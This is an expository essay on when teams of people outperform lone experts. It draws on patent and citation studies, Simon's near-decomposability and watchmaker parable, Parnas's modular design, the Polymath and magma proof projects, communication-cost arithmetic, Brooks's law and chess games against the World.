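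The economist Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, looked for the same trend among inventors. Inventors have to learn what is already known before they can add to it. If there is more to learn, they can study for longer, or they can learn a smaller part of the field and rely on colleagues who know the rest. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and he was perhaps the only person in the world who could have done it.

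In Jones's study of 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999, the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technological categories. Among about 55,000 inventors whose dates of birth he found on a public website, the average age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. The rate at which solo inventors changed fields between one patent and the next fell by about 6 per cent per decade. He left teams out of this measure because a specialist can seem to change fields just by joining different colleagues.

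He then compared fields, estimating how much knowledge lay behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and solo inventors in those areas were less likely to change fields. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. Yet the average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, so people in fields with more accumulated knowledge did not seem to study for longer.

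Jones's model explains this by assuming that people choose both a field and how much to learn. The knowledge behind a type of product, such as aircraft, forms a circle, and each inventor learns part of it. An invention needs people who together cover the whole circle, so an inventor who knows a third of it needs two colleagues. If some field required much longer study for the same reward, fewer people would enter it, and those who did would face less competition. Education therefore evens out across fields, and inventors in the deeper ones learn a smaller share of the circle. Over time, teams grow only if knowledge grows faster than education. Suppose each inventor knows half the circle, so two can cover it. If the amount to be known then doubles and each inventor learns 50 per cent more, each knows only three eighths of the circle and a team needs three people.

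The data are limited because the inventors whose ages Jones found were not a random sample, and people who patent alone may differ from those who work in teams. *Against the Burden of Knowledge* disputes the thesis, arguing that badly designed scientific institutions, or obstacles between an idea and a finished product, could explain disappointing growth despite more research. This objection mainly concerns Jones's account of economic growth and does not directly explain why teams are larger in fields with more knowledge behind them.

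If Jones is right, teams spread because nobody could know enough to work alone. That doesn't mean a team would outperform a person who knew everything relevant. His model assumes that broader knowledge makes an inventor more productive and that working in a team takes no extra effort. Real teamwork does take extra effort, which would give someone who had mastered everything relevant a further advantage over a team. The burden of knowledge is therefore a reason to divide the work in fields where no such person exists, but it has little bearing on fields that one expert can still master.

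### The growth of teams in science

Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007), in *The increasing dominance of teams in production of knowledge*, examined 19.9 million papers from five decades and 2.1 million patents. They counted any paper with more than one author as the work of a team and measured a paper's influence by its citations. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years. In the social sciences, teams wrote 17.5 per cent of papers in 1955 and 51.5 per cent in 2000. Single authors still wrote more than 90 per cent of papers in the arts and humanities.

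Expensive equipment cannot explain the whole trend. In mathematics, which needs little of it, the share of papers written by teams rose from 19 to 57 per cent. Teamwork may have grown in so many fields at once because researchers have more knowledge to master, but cheaper communication could also explain it.

Teams' citation advantage also grew. In science and engineering, their papers received 1.7 times as many citations as single-author papers in 1955, and 2.1 times as many in 2000. Excluding authors' citations of their own papers reduced the advantage by only 5 to 10 per cent, so teams having more members to cite their own work explains little of it. In the 1950s, the most cited papers were more likely to have a single author. By 2000, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a single author's to receive at least a thousand citations.

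### Small teams and disruptive work

Citations do not distinguish a paper that opens a new line of research from one that improves an existing line. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, tried to separate the two. They used more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014, and the version that *Nature* published in 2019 used 65 million. Their measure, the disruption index, depends on what later papers cite:

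*D* = (*N*_F − *N*_B) / (*N*_F + *N*_B + *N*_R)

*N*_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *N*_B the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *N*_R the number that cite only the references. A score of 1 means that later researchers cited the paper and none of its references, and a score of −1 means that they always cited it together with at least one of them. An important paper can have a low score. Wu and his co-authors include among their low-scoring examples a paper that reported the creation of a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, and helped win a Nobel Prize. Theorists had predicted the condensate long before, so later papers cited the earlier work too.

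Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell steadily as teams grew from one member to fifty, dropping by 70 per cent for papers, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 per cent for citations, but 72 per cent more likely to write one in the top 5 per cent for disruption. Large teams tended to build on recent, popular work, while small teams used older, less popular ideas and waited longer for recognition.

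Critics have since argued that the index penalises long reference lists. Suppose 12 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, eight cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and 20 cite only its references. Its score is (12 − 8)/40, or 0.10. If it had cited more of the relevant literature, four of those 12 papers might turn out to cite one of the added references too, and the number citing only the references might rise to 180. The score would then be (8 − 12)/200, or −0.02, although the paper's contribution would be the same. Larger teams cite more references, so they could seem less disruptive for this reason alone.

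Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reply that small teams keep their advantage after allowing for the number of references, citations and historical period. They say counting only the first five years of citations can make large teams look more disruptive, because small teams' work often takes a decade or more to show its influence.

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, dispute this with 47 million papers. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single-author papers, then recalculated the index. Larger teams now scored higher, whether citations were counted for two years, thirty years or without limit. They also devised a measure that compares a paper with its references one at a time and averages the results. Disruption increased with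 team size on this measure too, in all four scientific domains and in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s.

Deleting references at random also changes which references remain, and Huang and Xie acknowledge that the exercise does not establish cause and effect. To validate the new measure, they showed that it was better than the old one at distinguishing recognised breakthroughs, such as Nobel-winning papers, from ordinary papers. That test may favour any measure that rises with team size, because the Nobel-winning papers averaged 6.45 authors and comparable papers averaged 2.22. Their analysis leaves out patents and software, but for scientific papers it makes the small-team advantage an unsafe basis for deciding how to organise research.

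### Whether scientific teams outperform individuals

The spread of teams does not prove that they do better science than individuals, because scientists choose which projects to share and may choose the most promising ones. Reviewers have to approve a project that needs a large grant before it starts, while someone may write a minor comment alone in a week. If teams do take on the more promising projects, their papers would get more citations even if working together added nothing. Established scientists may also find it easier to attract collaborators.

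Wu and his co-authors tested for some of this by comparing papers that the same person had written in teams of different sizes, while allowing for subject matter. About a third of the link between team size and disruption disappeared, which suggests that that third came from different scientists doing different kinds of science. The test covered only disruption, so we cannot infer from it how much of the citation advantage would disappear. Comparing scientists with themselves also does not fully solve the problem, because a scientist may save their best ideas for joint projects.

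Changes in authorship conventions could also produce part of the trend. If a laboratory starts to list its technician and its head as authors, a paper that would have had one author now has three, although the same people did the same work. Wuchty and colleagues consider changing conventions a possible influence in biomedicine and high-energy physics, but they found similar trends in fields with different authorship habits. Credit may also encourage joint work directly. Two people who write two papers together can each list both, but if each wrote one alone, each could list only one. They would have a reason to collaborate even if working together were no more productive.

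The comparison also does not account for the hours that went into each paper. In the 1990s, science and engineering papers with two authors received 1.74 times as many citations as those with one. If each of the two worked as long as a single author would have, the pair received 13 per cent fewer citations per person-hour. If together they worked only as long as a single author would have, they received 74 per cent more. Publication records do not show which is closer to the truth, because they list authors but not the hours each one worked.

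## When a problem can be split

A specialist can contribute only if she can do part of the job separately. Whether she can depends largely on how much the choices within the job affect each other.

### Why splitting helps

Suppose a job requires six choices, each with ten options, and the only way to find the right options is to try them. If the choices are independent and a person can test each one by itself, she needs at most ten trials per choice and 60 in all. If she can only test complete sets of six, she may have to try a million (10⁶) sets.

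Six people who take one choice each can finish in the time it takes to do ten trials. If they divided up the million complete sets instead, each would have about 167,000 to test. But an expert working alone can get most of this saving too, by making the six choices one at a time. The six people would finish in a sixth of the time she takes, but would use the same number of person-hours.

*My decomposition of the alignment problem*, an essay about making AI systems pursue human aims, describes the saving in terms of degrees of freedom, which add up when subproblems are independent and multiply when they are not. Its author also warns that people cannot choose which subproblems are independent, because that depends on the problem.

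Even when the parts of a problem are independent, people also need a way to tell when each part is solved. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1962) described a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 500. In both safes, the right setting for one dial doesn't depend on the others. The faulty safe is easier to open only because the burglar can tell when a single dial is right. Simon thought that partial results in mathematics help in the same way, as long as the mathematician can recognise them as progress.

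The saving shrinks quickly when choices interact. If the best option for one choice depends on another, someone has to test the two together, which takes 100 trials instead of 20. For six choices with ten options each, the totals are:

| Which choices someone has to test together | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| One pair | 140 |
| Three separate pairs | 300 |
| Two groups of three | 2,000 |
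| A group of five, with one choice left over | 100,010 |
| All six | 1,000,000 |

The pattern of interactions matters as well as their number. Suppose one choice affects the other five, but those five do not affect each other. Five people can then test one choice each, which takes 50 trials for each of the ten options of the shared choice, or 500 in all. If the group instead fixes the shared choice at the start, it needs only 50 trials, but it may pick the wrong option.

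People often take that risk in real projects. An editor tells a handbook's contributors who its readers are and how long each chapter should be, and they then write separately. Her instructions are part of the interface between the chapters, meaning what each contributor must know about the other chapters to make their own fit.

### Near-decomposability

In most jobs, the parts affect each other at least a little. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them.

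His main example was a building that loses no heat to the outside. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. For each degree of temperature difference, his illustrative rate of heat flow is 100 between neighbouring cubicles in the same room, but only 1 or 2 through the wall of a room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will be about equally warm after a few hours, but the rooms will still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature.

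Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, but in the long run the rooms affect each other through their overall temperatures. Because they interact only in this way, one thermometer per room is enough to track these long-run changes. If a project has the same structure, people working on different parts can work independently from day to day and exchange occasional summaries.

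A made-up scoring rule shows how much a group could lose by ignoring weak interactions. Suppose the best option for each of the six choices is worth ten points on its own, and each pair of choices can add or subtract at most 0.1 point, depending on how well they go together. The 15 pairs can then change the total by at most 1.5 points. Six people who each pick the best option for their own choice will score at least 58.5, and no combination can score more than 61.5. But if each pair can add or subtract two points, which is still small compared with ten, the pairs can change the total by 30. The same six people might then score only 30 when the best possible score is close to 90.

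Simon conceded that very few of all conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thought that most of the complex systems we meet are. He included business firms, where people mostly deal with a few superiors, subordinates and colleagues, and where the boundaries between departments act like the walls of the rooms. This is better evidence about how firms are organized than about whether their work can be split. Two departments may rarely talk because their work is separate, or because nobody has noticed that their work is connected.

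*Simon on complexity* (2013) adds that in chaotic systems such as turbulent fluids, small initial differences can grow large, which makes it hard to separate one part's influence from another's. A weak interaction may therefore become strong. In an engineering project, a supplier's slight change to the size of a bolt could be harmless for months and then stop the machine from fitting together.

### The two watchmakers

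Simon also told a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but an interruption destroys only the one he is working on.

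Let *p* be the chance of an interruption while the watchmaker is adding a part. Adding a part takes 1/(1 − *p*) tries on average, and before every new try he has to put all the earlier parts back together. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, his notes for an MIT course, uses this to derive the average number of steps needed to complete an assembly of *k* parts. His result simplifies to

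*S* = [(1 − *p*)^(−*k*) − 1] / *p*

If the chance of interruption is 1 in 100 for each part, Hora needs about 10.6 steps to finish an assembly of ten and about 1,174 to finish the watch. Tempus has to add 1,000 parts in a row without an interruption, which takes about 2.3 million steps, or 1,973 times as many.

Simon's own estimate of Hora's advantage was about 4,000 times. He compared the 100 parts that Tempus loses in an average interruption with the five that Hora loses, a ratio of 20. But about nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed, and each of those takes all ten steps. His average attempt therefore takes nearly ten steps, so the ratio should have been about 10. This correction halves Hora's advantage to about 2,000 times.

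Hora's advantage depends on how often calls interrupt the work. If nobody calls, Tempus needs 1,000 steps and Hora needs 1,110, because Hora also has to join his subassemblies. By the same formula, Tempus is faster whenever the chance of interruption is below about 1 in 5,000 per part.

The parable shows that stable subassemblies help a single worker, since both men work alone. The subassemblies would also let Hora hire help. Without interruptions, 100 people could build the 100 small subassemblies at the same time in ten steps, ten of them could build the larger ones in another ten, and one could finish the watch in ten more. The watch would be finished in the time it takes to do 30 steps instead of 1,110, with the same total amount of work. Tempus could not use helpers, because he has nothing to give them that would hold together by itself.

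In intellectual work, the equivalent of the telephone call might be an illness, a resignation or the discovery of a mistake. If a mistake affects only one part, somebody can redo that part and keep the rest. But Simon's parable begins after Hora has designed a watch that divides into convenient parts. Someone dividing a new project still has to decide where its parts begin and end.

### Two ways to divide the same program

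In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, the computer scientist David Parnas (1972) examined that decision by dividing one small program in two ways. The program makes an index in which readers can find a title by any of its words. It repeatedly moves the first word of each title to the end until every word has been first, then sorts all the lines alphabetically. *Pride and Prejudice* would also appear as "and Prejudice Pride" and "Prejudice Pride and".

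Parnas used the word "module" for a part of a program, and he defined it as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram". He was therefore asking how to divide the work among programmers.

The conventional answer was to make each processing step a module. One programmer writes the module that reads the titles into memory, and others write the modules that produce the shifted lines, sort them and print them. Another module runs these in order. Each module works on tables that earlier ones left in memory, so the programmers have to agree on the exact layout of those tables before starting.

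Parnas preferred to give each module a design decision to hide from the others. In this version, only the line-storage module contains information about how the computer stores the titles. A programmer who needs the third character of the second word of the fifth title writes a request for it, and doesn't have to know where or how it is stored. Other modules hide how the program produces the shifted lines and when it sorts them.

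He then listed five decisions that somebody might later want to change, and worked out which modules each change would affect:

| Decision that changes | Modules affected, divided by processing step | Modules affected, divided by hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the titles in memory | All of them | Line storage |
| Packing characters four to a unit of memory | All of them | Line storage |
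| Listing where shifted lines begin, instead of storing them in full | Shifting, sorting and output | Shifting |
| Sorting the whole list before printing | Sorting and output | Sorting |

The same difference affects how soon people can work separately. When modules share tables, the layout affects every module's efficiency, so all the programmers have to design it together. When modules hide their design decisions, the programmers only have to agree on the names of the requests and what information goes with each one, so Parnas expected that they could start working separately much earlier.

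He pointed out that both versions could produce exactly the same running program. The finished product therefore does not determine how to divide the work. People might assume that a job cannot be split when they have only tried to split it in the wrong place.

The evidence is mostly an argument from one example, an index that a good programmer could write in a week or two without a team. Parnas reported that students had used his version successfully in a class project, but he gave no figures for how long either version took. He also warned that, without special tools, dividing by hidden decision can produce a slower program because the computer keeps switching between modules.

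Choosing what to hide is also difficult. Parnas later realized that he had made a design error by specifying the order in which the shifting module should list its lines. The other modules didn't need to know the order, and specifying it ruled out a version that produced the lines alphabetically from the start. If an expert can make this mistake in a small program, the managers of a large project will probably make many. Dividing work this way also depends on guessing which decisions will change, and an unexpected change may still affect every module.

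### The first Polymath project

Mathematics is a harder test, because mathematicians often don't know what the parts of a proof will be until they have nearly found it. In January 2009, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a problem that "does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks" (quoted in Nielsen, *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*).

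Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which resembles a statement about noughts and crosses in many dimensions. Suppose someone marks a fixed proportion of the cells in a grid, perhaps one in a hundred. If the grid has enough dimensions, the marked cells must include a complete line of a particular kind, however they are arranged. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved this in 1991 with advanced methods from dynamical systems. Gowers wanted an elementary proof, beginning with grids three cells wide.

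Anyone could take part by commenting on the blog. Under the rules Nielsen describes in *Reinventing Discovery*, each comment was supposed to contain a single idea, half-formed ideas were welcome, and people were discouraged from doing extensive work on their own. In the 37 days after the discussion opened on 1 February, 27 people contributed about 800 comments and 170,000 words. They included a schoolteacher from Arizona and Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

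The group succeeded. According to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009), Gowers had announced a proof of the special case by early March, and it could easily be extended to the whole theorem. The participants published their proof under a joint pen name in *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (2009), which also gave the first estimate of how many dimensions the theorem requires. *HJ numbers revisited* (2026), which greatly improves that estimate, calls their proof a landmark.

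The group achieved an impressive result but hardly divided the work. The rules kept people from finishing a part in private, so participants mainly read each other's ideas and added to them. That is closer to the Lorge and Solomon stage model, in which everyone attempts every stage and shares partial solutions. Not dividing the work was probably sensible here. Science News, in *Mathematics by collaboration*, reports that the approach that worked was almost totally different from the one Gowers had proposed. If he had divided his original plan into 27 tasks on the first day, most of them would have been useless.

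We also cannot tell whether the group outperformed an expert. Nobody had Tao or Gowers work on the theorem alone for the same 37 days, and nobody recorded how many hours the participants spent. Reading the whole discussion at 200 words a minute would take about 14 hours, or more than 380 person-hours for 27 people, and following a mathematical argument usually takes much longer than reading ordinary prose. The choice of problem may also have helped the group. *Project Polymath*, an article in Scientific American, suggests that the format may suit famous conjectures less well, because experts have already explored all the dead ends.

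### The Equational Theories Project

Fifteen years later, Tao launched a project that did divide the work. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that he and the other organisers chose its goal to suit a large group using computers.

The project was about magmas, which are among the simplest objects in algebra. A magma is a set with an operation, written here as ◇, that combines any two members to give a member of the same set. Some magmas obey laws such as the commutative law, *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*, which says that order makes no difference. The participants took the 4,694 simplest laws, which use the operation at most four times. For every ordered pair of different laws, they asked whether every magma that obeys the first must also obey the second. That made 4,694 × 4,693, or 22,028,942, questions.

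More than fifty people contributed between September 2024 and 14 April 2025, when they finished determining whether each possible implication was true. About 37 per cent were true. The participants wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. They also asked the same questions about finite magmas only, and answered all but two, which are mirror images of each other.

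Most of the 22 million questions did not have to be settled individually. If law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C, so the participants had to prove only 10,657 of the true implications directly. A single magma that obeys A but not B refutes the claim that A implies B, and one magma can refute thousands of implications at once. A computer search through all magmas with up to four members found 524 that together refuted more than 13 million. Only about two dozen hard cases needed delicate constructions of their own, and the hardest took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean from several contributors.

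The organisers could write down every question before anyone had answered one. A contributor could then work on a few implications with a single technique, without understanding what the others were doing. In the Polymath discussion, by contrast, a useful next step depended on the group's approach, which kept changing. The magma questions also ranged from trivial to very hard, so a method that failed on one often settled others.

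Checking was also easier to divide. Bolan and colleagues say that Polymath needed human moderators to review contributions and fit them together, and that moderating this way would have been impossible for millions of statements from people who mostly didn't know each other. Many of the informal proofs in the magma project contained serious errors, but Lean could reject a faulty proof without reference to the rest of the project. Participants could also use each other's results without having to trust each other's competence.

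The project still needed people who understood all of it. Contributors claimed tasks on a website, one person per task, but organisers had to create the tasks, help people who were stuck, repair the software and review the definitions. Reviewing the definitions was essential because Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Bolan and colleagues compare the organisers to the senior scientists in a large laboratory and wish they had appointed more at the start. Early on, for example, the participants developed a theory of one type of magma before noticing that Lean's standard library already contained one. By then so much work relied on their version that they decided not to replace it.

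Like Polymath, the project had no individual expert to compete against. An expert with the same software could have settled most of the questions alone by running the computer search, which took 165 hours of processor time. The fifty contributors mattered more for the remaining questions, where progress depended on many different techniques. A later contributor introduced one useful technique that the original participants hadn't known.

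### Conditions for splitting a problem

A problem is easy to split between people when its parts interact weakly, somebody can state the interfaces in advance, and people can check each part separately. A problem can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. The dials of the silent safe don't interact, but the burglar can't check them one at a time. A mathematician in the Polymath discussion could often check a colleague's small argument separately, but nobody could have said in February which arguments the finished proof would need. The programmers who divide Parnas's index by processing step can state their interfaces in advance, but they have to specify so much that a change to one table affects everyone.

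People have some control over these conditions. They can choose where to divide the work, as Parnas did, or agree on an interface early and accept a slightly worse result. They can also make parts easier to check, as the organisers of the magma project did by requiring proofs in Lean. But they cannot remove a dependence inherent in the problem, and in design work they may discover one only after making the parts.

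Finding a good way to split a problem can be most of the work. Saltzer warns that the right hierarchy can be very hard to pick out from thousands of wrong ones that look equally plausible. Finding it may require understanding the whole problem, which may take an expert. Suppose an expert would need 40 hours for a job and spends the first 30 working out how its parts fit together. If she then shares the remaining ten hours of work equally with four colleagues who are as fast as she is, and they never need to talk, the job still takes 32 hours, and adding more colleagues could not bring it below 30.

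## The cost of communication between people

Even when a job splits cleanly into parts, the people doing them have to tell one another what they have decided. How much effort this takes depends on bandwidth, the amount of usable information that passes between two people, or within one mind, in a given time. Yudkowsky doubts that groups can match a great mind, mainly because bandwidth is far higher inside a brain than between brains.

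### Minds joined by speech

Yudkowsky's fullest account of the argument is *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report that he and Hanson reprint in their debate volume. It starts with two processors joined only by a slow connection. One processor cannot send the other everything it has computed, so it sends a short message, and the receiver uses computing power to rebuild the rest.

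People have the same difficulty, since someone who has spent a day on a problem cannot copy her state of mind to a hundred colleagues, have each pursue a slightly different idea, and then merge the results into one mind. She has to describe what she found, and each listener has to work out again much of what she already understands. Yudkowsky sees education as a larger version of this problem, because everyone who wants to work at the frontier of a field needs years of schooling, no matter how many others have already had it.

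His evidence that this matters comes from the history of science. The number of scientists has grown enormously, but he judged that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concluded that an extra decade helps science much more than extra people do. He was relying on impressions rather than measurements, and he admitted that he knew most of the fields only from a distance. He also suggested explanations unrelated to bandwidth. The remaining problems may be harder, older scientists may hold up new ideas until they retire, and funding bodies may choose the wrong projects. If these account for most of the slowdown, we can learn little from it about how much communication holds groups back.

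In the 2011 debate, Hanson responded by focusing on what minds know rather than how they are connected. Most employees are useful because they have learned a particular job, largely from other people's experience. A programming language with many users improves faster than one with few because more people can contribute to it. Hanson also argued that the three great accelerations in human history, which came with the first humans, farming and industry, seem to have depended on better ways of spreading innovations. If so, people gained most of their abilities through the slow channels that Yudkowsky considers inadequate.

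The two arguments are compatible, because speech is a poor way to share a train of thought but often a good way to share its result. A mathematician may take years to find a proof that a colleague can read in a day. Yudkowsky considers a similar point in his report, where he imagines beings that can pass on none of what they learn, 1 per cent of it, or nearly all of it. The step from nothing to 1 per cent might be worth far more than the step from 1 per cent to 99. In that case, a hundred million people who communicate badly could still beat a thousand who communicate perfectly. Yudkowsky doubted that the later gains would be so small. He pointed out that the printing press, which only improved existing ways of communicating, seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing had.

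### The best size for a team

A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five people form 10 pairs and a hundred people form 4,950. Suppose that an expert would need *W* hours for a job, each member works at *s* times the expert's speed, and every pair has to talk for *c* hours. If the work divides evenly, each member has *W*/(*sn*) hours of it and talks to *n* − 1 colleagues. The elapsed time is therefore

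*T* = *W*/(*sn*) + *c*(*n* − 1)

As the team grows, each member has less work but more conversations. For the 40-hour job in the earlier example, with members as fast as the expert and an hour of talk per pair, the results are:

| People | Pairs | Elapsed hours | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 1 | 21 | 42 |
| 4 | 6 | 13 | 52 |
| 6 | 15 | 11.7 | 70 |
| 10 | 45 | 13 | 130 |
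| 20 | 190 | 21 | 420 |
| 40 | 780 | 40 | 1,600 |

Suppose a job would take one person 40 hours and can be divided evenly, but each member of a team must spend an hour talking with every other member. A team of six finishes fastest. Adding a second person saves 19 hours, adding a sixth saves 20 minutes, and adding a seventh makes the team slower. A team of 40 takes as long as one person, because each member has one hour of work and 39 hours of conversation.

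In general, the elapsed time is shortest when *n* is close to √(*W*/*sc*). At that size, members spend about half their time talking. If each pair needed to talk for 15 minutes instead of an hour, the best team would have 13 people and finish in about 6.1 hours. Making communication four times as fast doubles the best team size and roughly halves the elapsed time.

A bigger job can support a bigger team, but only if the time each pair spends talking grows more slowly than the work. If each pair needs an hour of talk, the best team for a 4,000-hour job has about 63 people and finishes 32 times as fast as the expert. But if each pair needs 100 hours because the job is a hundred times as large, the best team still has six people and finishes only 3.4 times as fast.

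The formula supports Yudkowsky's claim that each extra person adds less. It doesn't set a fixed limit on what groups can do, because the result depends on how much communication the job needs. It also leaves out the gains from specialising that Becker and Murphy weigh against coordination costs, and it assumes that everyone has to talk to everyone else.

### Work that has to happen in order

Some work cannot be shared even if communication takes no time or effort. Yudkowsky observes that nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, because later inventions build on earlier ones. He also quotes a saying from the software industry that nine women cannot have a baby in one month.

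The computer designer Gene Amdahl raised the same problem in 1967 for computers with several processors, and the rule that now has his name also applies to people. Let *f* be the fraction of a job that has to happen one step at a time. If *n* people share the rest equally, and nobody needs to talk, the group finishes faster than one person by a factor of

1 / [*f* + (1 − *f*)/*n*]

If a tenth of a job has to be done in order, ten people are 5.3 times as fast as one, and a hundred people are 9.2 times as fast. No number of people can be more than ten times as fast. The expert spent 30 of her 40 hours working out how the parts fitted together, so a group could do her job at most a third faster than she did alone.

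This limit slows a group in addition to the time its members spend talking. If 4 of the 40 hours of work in the earlier job must be done before the rest can be divided, six people need 4 hours for the opening stage, 6 for their shares of the work and 5 for conversation, so they finish in 15 hours instead of 11.7. Better communication could shorten the conversations but not the opening stage.

### Adding people to a late project

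Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a rule now known as Brooks's law. Someone has to divide the work again, experienced staff have to stop to train the newcomers, and more people need to talk to each other.

Suppose that five people have 200 hours of work left, so they will finish in 40 hours. Their manager adds five more people. Each newcomer needs 20 hours of one-on-one training from an existing member, so nobody does any of the remaining work during those 20 hours. The ten people then need another 20 hours to do it, so the project finishes when it would have finished without the newcomers. If each newcomer also has to talk for an hour with everyone else on the team, the project finishes about seven hours later.

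With 400 hours of work left, the original five people would need 80 hours. The enlarged team would need about 67, including time for training and communication. So newcomers can help if they arrive early enough to make up for the time spent training them.

Brooks based the law on experience and called it an outrageous oversimplification. Around 1990, Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick tested it with computer simulations of software projects. In their simulations, adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it later. That agrees with the arithmetic above, but their results depend on what they assumed about training and communication.

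Records of real projects have been used to test whether larger teams produce less per person. *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2016) examined 58 open-source software projects with more than 30,000 contributors and found that output per developer fell as teams grew. The fall seemed to be related to how quickly links multiplied between developers who edited the same files. An earlier study of open-source projects had found the opposite, that developers become more productive in larger teams. In both studies, the number of changes to the code is a crude measure of output, and projects that attract more people may also be harder. The evidence that output per person falls in larger software teams is reasonable, but it does not directly test the effect of adding people to a project that is already late.

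### What a hierarchy saves and loses

Most large organisations avoid having every pair talk. Suppose 31 people have a 1,000-hour job and each conversation takes an hour. If every pair talks once, there are 465 conversations, and the job takes about 62 hours. By the earlier formula, 31 is close to the best size for such a team.

Suppose the same people form five teams, each with five members and a leader, under one head. People talk to everyone in their own team, including its leader, and the leaders talk to each other and to the head. That leaves 90 pairs of people who talk to each other. If they share the work so that everyone finishes together, the job takes about 38 hours, and the total falls from 1,930 person-hours to 1,180.

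The saving depends on putting people who need to talk into the same team. Simon's building, where heat moves easily within a room and slowly between rooms, is a good model of a job that suits a hierarchy. If two people in different teams need to talk, their messages have to go through both leaders. If each leader passes on 80 per cent of what matters, only 64 per cent arrives. A leader may not realise that a detail matters to the other team, because she knows its work less well.

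Leaders can become a bottleneck too. In this example, a leader has ten conversations and an ordinary member has five. A leader with more people under her would have less time for each, while adding another layer of leaders would make messages pass through more people.

Research on real teams does not identify one best arrangement. *Patterns of ties in problem-solving networks and their dynamic properties* cites an analysis of 37 studies of teams of three to 15 people, small enough for everyone to talk to each other. Teams did modestly better when more of their members were linked to each other and when their leader was central to the network. Other studies found that a moderate number of links was best, or that the number made no difference. *Collective intelligence in teams* points out that larger groups naturally split into subgroups, and that constant discussion among all members is often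 less desirable in such groups.

### Kasparov against the World

Chess allows a comparison between a large group and an outside expert. A game has a clear result, and the group's members can divide the analysis of a position by examining different moves.

In 1999, Garry Kasparov, the world's leading chess player, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars recommended moves to the voters, and a fifth master also advised them. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. He said he had never put so much effort into anything, and later called it the greatest game in the history of chess.

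Yudkowsky granted that the World team played far better than its best members could have played alone, but he thought it significant that thousands of brains still lost to one. He estimated that the voters together had about 10¹⁸ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, while Kasparov had about 10¹⁴. Yudkowsky acknowledged that many voters were too weak to help, but he thought this handicap was typical of human groups, because people cannot copy a strong player's skill to everyone else.

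The World team's 5,000 voters could never have all talked to one another, since they formed about 12.5 million pairs. The team relied heavily on one of its four young advisers, Irina Krush, a 15-year-old American. She gathered analysis from the public forum, added her own, and explained her recommendations. The voters followed them at nearly every move from the tenth to the fiftieth. At move 58 her recommendation reached the organisers too late to appear with the others. The voters chose a different move, and the game ended four moves later.

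Krush's role makes the match harder to interpret. Far less thinking went into each move than the number of voters implies, because most voters either followed the advice or considered moves that stronger players had already examined. The team was more like a few strong analysts with many helpers. It lost but held out for 62 moves against the best player in the world, which suggests that a hierarchy can overcome some of the difficulty of communication.

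Yudkowsky later noted that Kasparov had apparently been reading the World team's forum. He thought this weakened the match as evidence about how well groups scale, without quite invalidating it. Kasparov could see his opponents' plans while keeping his own private. Thousands of strangers would have found it hard to cooperate without discussing their ideas in public, so their communication also gave information to Kasparov.

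### Carlsen against the World

A larger group did better in 2025, when more than 143,000 people played one game against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, on Chess.com. According to LatestLY (2025), each side had 24 hours per move, the group voted on its moves, and Chess.com had predicted that Carlsen would win by a wide margin. The group instead forced a draw by repeating the position. TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, quotes Carlsen as saying that his opponents had played "very, very sound chess", though perhaps not the most enterprising moves.

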